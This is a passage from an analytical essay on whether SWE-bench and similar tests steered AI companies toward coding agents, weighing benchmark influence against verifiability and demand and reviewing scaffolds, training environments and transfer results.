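A similar argument concerns the choice of research problems. The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who relied heavily on statistics to judge progress in the Vietnam War. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of steps in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, disregards what it can't quantify, presumes that the unmeasured things are unimportant, and finally denies that they exist.

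They believe AI encourages this in science because every machine-learning method needs a number to improve, and most need a lot of data in a convenient format. Their example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. A program can propose thousands of candidates that should conduct ions well. But a usable battery material must also be stable where it touches other parts, cheap to manufacture and preferably recyclable, and someone has to judge which of these problems is limiting progress. Researchers who start with the tool and look for a use for it are likely to choose conductivity, because the program can already optimize it.

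As evidence, Bisht and colleagues cite a *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. It covered 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained for the task identified 310,957 of them as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

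As a group, however, papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers converted each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread out. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. This figure compares two groups of papers, not two periods, though people often repeat it as if science had shrunk by 4.63%. Papers using AI made up only 0.75% of the total, far too few to narrow science as a whole by that much.

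Hao and colleagues also examined why AI was used more on some topics than others. The amount of available data made a large difference, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made little. They compare this to searching under a lamppost, and they worry about questions such as the origins of natural phenomena, where data are inherently scarce. On this account, abundant data would attract effort in science as a ready-made test suite does in software.

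The parallel is limited because the study is about scientists using AI, not about benchmarks. The researchers also say they can't fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists might be both quicker to adopt AI and more inclined to work on crowded topics. Most of the papers used older techniques, and the evidence on language models is preliminary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that theoretical models by Gans suggest the effect could even reverse, because moderately capable AI makes familiar research easier and so more attractive, while very capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore.

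Competitions with numerical scores do not always narrow a field. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became known through one, and scientists then moved toward neglected subjects because it supplied data where there had been none. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development has not shifted in the same way so far.

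### What should happen if the critics are right

If convenience determines which tests exist, and those tests determine what companies build, agents should keep improving fastest at work that a program can grade. The gap between their ability in software and in management should widen, even though managers as a group earn more than twice as much as computing workers. The critics' case would be much weaker if agents developed mainly on software tests were equally good at management and law, because the lack of tests in those fields would then have done little harm.

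Engineering offers a chance to observe this effect. Wang and colleagues found almost no agent tests in the field in March 2026. By September, *EngiWorld* (2026) had introduced 1,301 tasks across six engineering fields and 26 software applications. Experts specify what makes a result acceptable, and AI turns their criteria into a program that checks it. If effort follows tests, agents should now improve faster at engineering than at equally digital work without a comparable benchmark. The critics would add that the benchmark covers only engineering done in software with checkable results, and that agents may improve much less at the rest of the job.

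Critics and supporters of benchmarks both expect new tests to produce new abilities, but they disagree about what happens to a valuable test that is slow or expensive to run. The critics expect developers to ignore it in favor of cheaper ones, much as researchers left many new datasets unused before 2020. In science, they expect AI to keep drawing researchers toward subjects with plenty of data. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the Hao study, predicts that without deliberate intervention, scientists' incentives will keep favoring improvements to existing knowledge over new discoveries.

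## The case that checkability and demand decide the investment

A third view is that AI companies would have worked on software whether or not SWE-bench existed, because programming is easy to train models on, profitable to sell, and useful inside the companies themselves. On this view, SWE-bench became famous because it measured something the companies were already trying to improve. Supporters and critics of benchmarks both assume the reverse, that publishing a test changes what companies work on.

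The order of events fits this view fairly well. GitHub began charging for Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2022, sixteen months before SWE-bench appeared. But the coding test HumanEval was already about a year old by then, so the dates can't show that companies would have invested without any public test. The case depends mainly on the reasons companies had for choosing software.

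### Why code is easy to train on

In reinforcement learning, the grader has to be cheap to run, because the model needs many attempts. It also has to be reliable, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including mistakes the grader misses. For code, a computer can run tests and return a score without a person involved.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned this into a general claim. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. With a new diet, the imbalance is reversed, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which depends on five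 conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

SWE-bench comes close to meeting the second and third conditions, since a project's tests usually run in seconds or minutes and can run on many computers at once. It fails the fifth on any single task, because a patch either passes or doesn't, but Wei points out that averaging over many tasks produces a graded score. SWE-bench is weakest on the fourth, as OpenAI's screening of the tests showed.

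Wei also observes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. This matters to the third view because, if the same properties make a task suitable for both testing and training, an ability can have a famous benchmark and improve quickly without the benchmark having caused the improvement.

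Wei's own evidence is thin. He notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but few popular benchmarks are hard to verify, so there is little to compare them with. The law also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so its defenders could explain away any failure by saying the task was impossible.

Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which companies train largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. It found this difference on three of the four measures it examined, one of which was a collection of mathematics tests. However, these measures also consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the models improved at anything else.

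Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. He calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a job, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), because it determines how far an AI can "practice". To practice, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward. In a later post that Willison also quotes, Karpathy uses this idea to explain why OpenAI's free voice assistant fumbles very simple questions while its best coding model can work for an hour and reorganize an entire codebase. One reason he gives is that programming offers rewards a machine can verify.

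Karpathy thinks a model's abilities depend on the labs' choices as well as on verifiability. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports a 2026 talk in which he said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". His example was that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, which he attributed to what OpenAI had included in the training. Chess has always been easy to check, so checkability makes training possible, but a lab still has to decide that an ability is worth training.

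### A patch, a proof and a battery material

The cost of checking varies enormously between tasks that are all, in principle, checkable.

| Task | How the check works | Time for one check | What a pass leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | A program runs the project's tests | Seconds to minutes | Whether the code is easy to maintain, and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover |
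| Formal proof | A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step | Often seconds to minutes, longer for very large proofs | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
| New battery material | People make the material, build cells from it, and charge and discharge them repeatedly | Months | Whether a factory could produce it cheaply |

A proof checker is the most reliable of these graders. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whereas a patch can pass every test and still be wrong in an untested case. But most mathematicians write in ordinary prose, which a checker can't read, so someone has to translate the problem into the checker's language.

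The battery material takes far longer to test, and more computing power can't shorten the wait. If a cell takes four hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take five and a half months. A laboratory can test many cells side by side, but each one requires materials, equipment and a technician's time. A company could instead train a model on quick simulations of how well a material conducts ions, but that check would fail Wei's fourth condition, because a usable material needs other properties too.

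Even for software, someone usually has to do a lot of preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, before solutions can be checked quickly. Wei calls this front-loading. The SWE-bench researchers had plenty of setup work but didn't have to write any tests, because the projects' developers had been writing them for years for their own reasons. Few other professions have such a large supply of ready-made tests.

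These graders work because someone has already solved the problem. Kim distinguishes between a problem that comes with its own check and one that resembles others with known answers. An agent repairing a new bug often faces the second kind, since nobody has written a test for the repair yet. Companies can still train it on thousands of old bugs and hope that the skill carries over. Training therefore requires checkable practice problems, but the work customers eventually want doesn't have to be checkable.

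### What customers pay for

Coding agents have also sold very well. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months of its public launch that year and was over $2.5 billion by February 2026. By June it had passed $14 billion, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article about Claude Code's rivalry with OpenAI's Codex. Growth then slowed sharply, and the tracking firm TickerTrends estimated the rate at $15.1 billion in August.

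At that rate, Claude Code would earn about $3.8 billion a quarter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Claude Code therefore probably supplied a little over a fifth of that revenue. Programming's share must be larger, because other companies that sell coding tools also pay to run them on Claude. The Decoder's figure of nearly half is software's share of agents' actions. It leaves out ordinary conversations with chatbots, so it doesn't show programming's share of all AI use.

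Office workers who don't program bring in much less revenue each. Anthropic's IPO filing puts the average for these business users at under $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. But the filing also shows demand spreading to general office work. Early adoption of Claude Cowork, an agent for such work released in January 2026, outpaced that of Claude Code at the same stage.

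OpenAI's Codex has followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that it had over 5 million weekly users in June, more than six times as many as in February. Most were developers, but about 20% were other knowledge workers, whose number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. By October, Codex and an office product, ChatGPT for Work, together had over 40 million weekly users, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), but this combined figure doesn't show how many people use these agents for programming.

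Some investors think products like these matter more than test scores. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies and says "the moat is not the benchmark". Its analysts expect a lead on a benchmark to lose half its value within six to twelve months, whereas a customer that has built Claude Code into its testing and compliance systems can't easily switch. If customers behave this way, an AI developer has good reason to improve its coding agent even when nobody is following its benchmark scores.

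Sales came too late to explain why companies first invested in coding agents. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts Anthropic's total revenue in 2023, the year SWE-bench appeared, at $41 million, and Claude Code didn't exist until 2025. The original investment must have been a bet on future demand, though revenue from coding agents can explain why companies continue to invest in them. High benchmark scores may have encouraged that bet, and may also have persuaded some customers.

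Checkability probably also helped create the demand. DoNews points out that programmers already had clear tasks, a codebase and test results, so they can tell more easily than other office workers whether an agent has finished the job. A manager who asks an agent for a strategy has no equivalent way to check whether it's any good.

### Agents that speed up AI research

AI companies also use their own coding agents. Much of AI research is writing programs that prepare data, train models and analyze the results, so an agent that programs well can help build its successor. Mowshowitz reads this as the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, where the company refers to "closing the loop" and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, Anthropic would want better coding agents even if it couldn't sell them.

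Anthropic already uses coding agents heavily. rentierdigital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* describes a June 2026 paper in which Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that this was just faster coding, entirely under human control. His objection is about how alarming the trend is, and a company could want faster coding whether or not the trend is alarming.

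More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and METR (2026) worked out what this might imply. One of its models uses the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how different inputs combine. If *C* is the amount of code, *R* is all the other work and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, then output is proportional to

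*C*^*β* × *R*^(1−*β*)

With *β* at one half and the other work unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in all the models METR tried. These results rest on the assumption that each line of code is as useful as before, but agents may simply write longer programs.

An experiment avoids that assumption but covers much less. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

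The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

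The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Other reasonable analyses of the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure could mean that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Because the index consists of benchmarks, it mainly covers well-specified tasks. This means the best evidence that coding agents speed up research comes from the kind of test whose value is in dispute.

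Anthropic's concern about the effect matters more to the third view than the effect's size. But most of this evidence comes from 2026, so it can't show that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI chose software for this reason three years earlier.

### Why not management and law?

If companies followed demand alone, we would expect them to have put far more effort into management and law, which are valuable, mostly digital and, as Wang and colleagues found, barely tested. This neglect is the hardest fact for the third view to explain. Its defenders can answer that the work is too hard to check. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, and nobody can rerun a company's reorganization with a different plan to see whether it would have gone better.

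People can create checkability, which that answer treats as a fixed property of the work. A company could pay lawyers to hide errors in a thousand contracts and then reward a model for finding them. Karpathy himself thinks a start-up can train an excellent model in a field the big companies have ignored if it builds a suitable training environment. AI companies already buy such environments, so the shortage of them for legal work partly reflects what the companies have chosen to buy.

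Investment can make work checkable only up to a point. Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, argues that a machine can check only facts that someone has stated as tests, and that two people would rarely write the same tests for the same system. In software, the remaining disagreements are often about style or unusual cases, but with a business strategy, people may disagree about what would count as success.

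The view is more convincing if it says that companies weigh the value of an ability against the cost of building a grader for it. Software was valuable and came with millions of tests that programmers had already written. Law was valuable too, but its graders would have cost much more to build. In this version, public benchmarks can still have some influence on companies, because a good benchmark gives everyone a grader or at least a method for building one, and SWE-bench provided both.

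### If a coding benchmark disappeared

If this view is right, we should expect companies to invest in work that is cheap to check and profitable, with or without a leaderboard. A cheap and reliable way to grade legal work would greatly change how companies train their models, even if its inventor kept it private, while a famous new test of management would have little effect if it needed a panel of executives to judge every answer. We should also expect companies to improve quickly at parts of AI research that no public benchmark covers, as long as they can measure the results themselves.

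If checkability and demand decide the investment, companies should keep investing in coding after they abandon a coding benchmark. Early evidence supports this. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the abilities of the best models, and PitchBook notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. But the company remained interested in programming. Codex grew to 20 million weekly users by August, and in November EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) described it as central to OpenAI's competition with Anthropic for business clients.

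But user numbers don't measure investment, and OpenAI had another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it reported scores. If benchmarks steer development, we would also expect a company to replace one software test with a harder one. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to see what companies do when they no longer trust any public coding test. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in Pro may bring that situation closer.

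## Whether agents were designed and trained around SWE-bench

Outsiders can rarely see why a company invests in an ability, but many research groups have published their agents' code, prompts and training data, which show in some detail how closely they fitted those agents to SWE-bench.

### Three scaffolds and what they assume

Human programmers work in editors that flag errors and jump between files. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models also need tools designed for them. An ordinary command line gave a model no simple way to change a few lines of a file, and no warning when a change was invalid. SWE-agent instead gives the model a search tool, a file viewer and an editor. A search shows at most 50 results, and if there are more, the model gets a message suggesting a narrower query. The editor discards a change that contains certain errors and has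 the model try again. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five results to a line each, because long histories distract models and cost money.

With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% on a plain command line. Small design choices made a large difference. When the search command showed matches one at a time, the model tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or context window. With that design, it solved 12.0%, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no special search command.

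The researchers made these choices by watching the agent work on examples from SWE-bench's development set, which is separate from the graded tasks, and by trying many combinations of settings. SWE-agent was therefore designed around the benchmark. But its tools also helped on HumanEvalFix, a test of short debugging problems, where SWE-agent solved 88% to 90% of the problems in Python, JavaScript and Java. Earlier scores for GPT-4 were between 47% and 50%.

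Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model should choose its own steps at all. An agent may take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and a mistake early on can mislead it for the rest of the run. Agentless fixes the order of work instead:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks the suspicious ones. A search for code resembling the issue adds more.
2. From an outline of those files, the model picks the relevant classes and functions, and then the exact places to edit.
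3. It writes several candidate patches.
4. It writes tests that should reproduce the reported bug, and the scaffold runs them on the original code to select the best one.
5. The scaffold runs that test and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits the winner.

Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite for $0.70 per issue, the best result among open-source systems at the time. According to Xia and colleagues, OpenAI adopted it to show how well GPT-4o and o1 could code.

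The final step closely resembles SWE-bench's grading. The model's own test stands in for the hidden fail-to-pass tests, and the project's existing tests stand in for the pass-to-pass tests. The sequence suits a task with one reported fault that can be repaired in a few places. It has no step for asking the user a question or changing the plan halfway through.

Agents that choose their own steps also received instructions suited to the benchmark. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) print the prompt they used with SWE-agent. They told the agent that all the necessary changes to the tests had already been made, and asked for "minimal changes" to the other files. They then recommended reading the relevant code, reproducing the error, editing, checking that the error was gone, and thinking about unusual cases. Engineers who fix a bug often write a test for it too, as the pull requests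 behind SWE-bench show, but an agent gains nothing on SWE-bench by submitting tests because the grader supplies its own.

By 2025 the special tools mattered much less. The project page *mini-swe-agent* explains that the developers wanted to know whether an agent 100 times smaller than SWE-agent could work nearly as well. The agent they built has about 100 lines of Python at its core and a similar amount of supporting code. SWE-bench lists results from this scaffold in a table called "Bash Only", after the standard command-line language. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 11.0% of Lite under much the same conditions. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved 74% of Verified.

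Simple scaffolds caught up mainly because the models improved. The SWE-smith paper lists GPT-4o at 38.8% on Verified in Agentless, which uses a fixed sequence of steps, and 23.0% in SWE-agent, a difference of almost 16 points. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, could plan almost as well as the scaffold's designers. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 50.8% in an Agentless-style workflow and 49.0% as an agent that chose its own steps. Claude 4 Sonnet later reached 72.7% as an agent.

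SWE-bench's influence on model training is more important than its influence on scaffolds. Developers can discard a scaffold tuned to SWE-bench when a better model arrives, but the effects of training a model for the benchmark persist in every product that uses that model.

### Turning a repair task into a training environment

The 19,000 pairs of problems and fixes that Jimenez and colleagues published for training lacked something essential. They contained finished patches, but no installed copies of the projects in which to run tests. A model could learn to imitate the patches but couldn't find out whether its own attempts worked. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, fixed this largely by reusing SWE-bench's own software:

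1. They selected 358 Python projects with many contributors and pull requests.
2. SWE-bench's extraction script turned the projects' pull requests into 64,689 candidate tasks.
3. They narrowed the set to 11 projects, none of which is in SWE-bench, and worked out which supporting software each task needed. This took about 200 hours of human work.
4. SWE-bench's validation script checked each task against its human fix, which left 2,438 tasks.
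5. An agent attempts a task in its own isolated copy of the project. At the end, a program runs the tests and records a success or a failure.
6. The researchers use these results to train a model.

SWE-bench follows nearly the same procedure as a training environment until the last step, when it uses the result to calculate a score rather than to change the model.

Developers can make that change in two main ways. The simpler way is to collect successful runs, often from a stronger model, and train a weaker model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues did this with 491 runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other way is reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The Kimi-Dev team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model try each problem ten times. A patch scored 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the training compared each score with the average for that problem.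 If three of the ten attempts pass, the average is 0.3, so each success counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3. The training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

If all ten attempts fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The team therefore set aside problems that the model had failed 16 times out of 16, and brought them back once it had improved. This is one reason a training set needs thousands of tasks of varied difficulty, and why a supply of ready-made tests is valuable.

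### The training sets and their gains

Preparing tasks by hand was slow, so other groups looked for faster methods. SWE-smith starts with a working project and breaks it. A language model rewrites a function badly, a program deletes a loop or reverses a condition, or a model undoes an old pull request. If an existing test now fails, repairing the damage becomes a task. When the team tried both methods on Flask, a small web framework in SWE-bench, the original method took an estimated 38 hours of human work to produce 11 tasks, while deliberately breaking the code produced 267 in under an hour. Creating all 50,137 tasks in SWE-smith cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

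In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) started from about 11 million pull requests and, instead of running tests, rewarded Meta's Llama model according to how closely its patch resembled the human one. The reward ranged from 0 to 1, with a penalty of −1 for a badly formatted answer. This takes less computation than running tests, but it gives a low reward to a correct repair that looks different from the human one. ByteDance's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) came with a training set, Multi-SWE-RL, of fully installed projects on which tests can be run. The projects are in seven languages other than Python, and the company invited outside programmers to add more.

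| Training set or model | Tasks | Verified before | Verified after | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 7.0% | 20.6% | Imitating 491 successful runs |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 6.8% | 40.2% | Imitating 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| SWE-RL | Selected from 11 million pull requests | 5.4% | 34.8% | Reinforcement learning; the model received the correct files in both tests |
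| Multi-SWE-RL | 4,723 | None reported | None reported | Released for others to use |
| Kimi-Dev | 1,024 in each round of reinforcement learning | None reported | 48.0% | Training on GitHub data, then reinforcement learning |

These gains are not all of the same kind. Llama formatted its answers correctly only 12.2% of the time before SWE-RL's training and 95.6% of the time afterward, so much of its jump from 5.4% to 34.8% came from learning the answer format. Wei and colleagues also trained a version by imitation, which formatted its answers just as reliably and scored 29.6%, about five points below the version trained with reinforcement learning.

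In SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the smaller model learned from more capable ones. The gains show that ability can pass from Claude to a model anyone can download, but not that practice on these tasks creates new ability. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their model's own successful runs to the training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

Many headline scores also depend on repeated attempts. Kimi-Dev's score rises from 48.0% to 60.4% when it writes 40 patches and 40 tests per issue and submits the patch that does best on its own tests. SWE-RL's full system solved 41.0% of issues by generating 500 patches for each. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports 51% for another training set of this kind, a score that took 26 attempts per issue according to the SWE-smith paper.

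All four teams that trained models kept SWE-bench's projects out of their training data, but they still imitated the benchmark closely. To write issue descriptions for its artificial bugs, the SWE-smith team showed a language model a random description from SWE-bench Verified and told it to copy the style. When the team compared types of bug, those made by undoing pull requests gave the best results. The team had expected this because these bugs most resemble SWE-bench's, but their advantage over the best artificial bugs was within the margin of error.

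Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. When the SWE-smith team trained on 500 runs from each dataset, SWE-smith's data did better than SWE-Gym's. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports the reverse, with SWE-smith slightly behind SWE-Gym despite having far more tasks. That project collected real pull requests on a large scale and raised a small Qwen model's score on Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

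SWE-smith also measured how much a developer could gain by preparing a model for a single project. After 700 extra training runs on SymPy, the algebra package that supplies a sixth of the original benchmark, the finished model's score on recent SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with a slight loss elsewhere. There were only 22 such tasks, so the gain is about two tasks. Still, a company that wanted a higher score could do the same for Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified.

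General models are now also trained on repair tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a general-purpose reasoning model that was trained with reinforcement learning to write patches. Its developers used a simplified version of Agentless, which divides the work into finding the fault, repairing it and checking the patch.

### Who pays for training environments

The companies with the best models don't publish their training sets, but some information about what they buy is public. Barber and Denain write in Epoch AI's newsletter that training environments are central to how these companies train models. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

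That figure came from internal discussions, and actual purchases may have been much smaller. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Wing still considers Anthropic the largest buyer. Both figures could be right if Anthropic builds most of its environments itself, buys many for other kinds of work, or never carried out the larger plan.

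TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* names some of the companies that sell these environments. Mechanize and Prime Intellect are start-ups founded to do so, while Mercor and Surge are large data-labeling companies that are moving into the business. An investor told TechCrunch that all the big AI companies also build environments in-house. According to SemiAnalysis, they outsource some of the work because an environment for practicing computer use may require someone to copy an existing website, which is slow and routine. Dataconomy (2025) also lists Scale AI as a seller. Scale publishes SWE-Bench Pro, so it sells training material to customers who want to do well on its own test.

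How much a company should pay for a task depends on what it costs to train on. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and that a million tokens cost $15. The cost of using one task once is then

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the company uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. SWE-smith's tasks cost less than three cents each to make, but a single pass through all 50,137 would cost about $24 million on these assumptions. Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, concludes that cheap ones are a false economy. An AI company pays less than list price for its own computing, but the conclusion would hold even if the true cost were a tenth as high.

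These figures don't separate out spending on coding. Wing combines coding with computer use, and the $1 billion covers environments of every type. Money is clearly also going to environments for other professions. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the head of Mercor describes an environment for legal work that the company built with lawyers from leading firms. The interviewer puts Mercor's growth at $1 billion to $2 billion in annualized revenue in about four months. Not all of that revenue comes from environments, let alone legal ones. Still, companies that cared only about famous public tests would have little reason to buy legal environments.

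### Whether the training carries over to other work

If training on SWE-bench-style tasks in Python teaches general programming, it should also help with programs in other languages. SWE-smith provides the clearest test, because the same team measured one model before and after training it only on Python tasks. On Verified, also in Python, the model gained 33.4 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 similar tasks in nine other languages, it went from 6.5% to 8.4%, or about six more tasks.

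After reading some of the runs, the researchers offered a tentative explanation that the model had become better at working through a task over many turns but sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were plainly in another language. They used a fairly small model and only about 5,000 runs, and they expect more varied data to help.

ByteDance's results for commercial models look even worse, but the tasks are not equally difficult across languages. Using versions of one scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.2% of the Python tasks in Verified, but 21.9% of the Java tasks, 7.5% of the Go tasks and 2.2% of the TypeScript tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. Annotators judged that 68% of the JavaScript tasks would take over an hour, compared with 9% of the Python ones. Comparing only tasks rated at fifteen minutes or less removes some of this difference in difficulty, and a large gap in solve rates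 remains. In a version of SWE-agent, Claude solved 62% of these easy tasks in Python and 11% in Go. But the human fixes for these tasks average 27 lines in Go and five in Python.

The scaffolds also put languages other than Python at a disadvantage. ByteDance's engineers had to adapt all three scaffolds they used, because they were built for Python. C and C++ projects produce compiled files, which could end up in an agent's patch and make it unusable. OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold, turned tabs into spaces when it displayed a patch, which ruined many Go patches. The engineers removed the final stage of Agentless because running tests in so many languages was too cumbersome.

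Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on SWE-bench Multilingual than on Multi-SWE-bench. Using SWE-agent, it solved 43% of the Multilingual tasks and 58.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Multi-SWE-bench therefore probably exaggerates how much ability the model loses outside Python. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a large commercial model keeps much of its skill when it switches languages, while a small model trained on a few thousand Python runs keeps very little.

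SWE-RL tested transfer to more distant tasks. Wei and colleagues used five kinds of test unrelated to repairing issues to compare Llama trained by reinforcement learning with Llama trained by imitation.

| Test | Llama before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, completion) | 29.1 | 29.1 | 24.3 |
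| Reasoning about what code does (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics, any clear answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

Reinforcement learning on repairs lowered none of the model's scores and greatly improved its reasoning about code. The paper's summary also lists library use as an improvement, but that score didn't change. The paper emphasizes a rise in the mathematics score from 63.2 to 73.7, but most of that comes from a strict rule about answer format, which only the newly trained model followed consistently. Under the lenient rule in the table, the gain is 2.8 points. The imitation-trained model got worse on three of the five tests, even though its training mix included general coding and conversation.

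The Kimi-Dev experiments show strong transfer between two ways of repairing software issues. The team trained its model on the fixed Agentless sequence of steps, then taught it to work as an agent that chooses its own steps. The model needed about 8 million tokens of example agent runs to match the best result that a version without the Agentless training reached with about 400 million. Without any example runs, however, the model did worse as an agent after reinforcement learning than before it. The team suspects that the model had adapted too closely to the Agentless format. The team also reports that the skills carried over to SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench-Live, two other issue-repair benchmarks.

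These findings suggest that training on repairs teaches some general habits, such as checking one's reasoning and persisting over many steps, and a lot that is specific to the language and the format. Reinforcement learning seems to produce more of the general habits than imitation does, though only SWE-RL compared the two directly. The experiments don't cover agents that book travel, fill in spreadsheets or search the web. Kimi-Dev's developers leave testing whether their approach helps outside software to future work.

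### Separating the benchmark's influence from demand

SWE-bench clearly influenced researchers' methods. They reused its scripts to build training tasks, copied the style of its issue descriptions, wrote prompts to suit its hidden tests, and used its scores to choose between designs. Most of the published work concentrated on isolated repairs in Python, though coding agents could have practiced reviewing other people's code, asking users about vague requests, or looking after one project for months.

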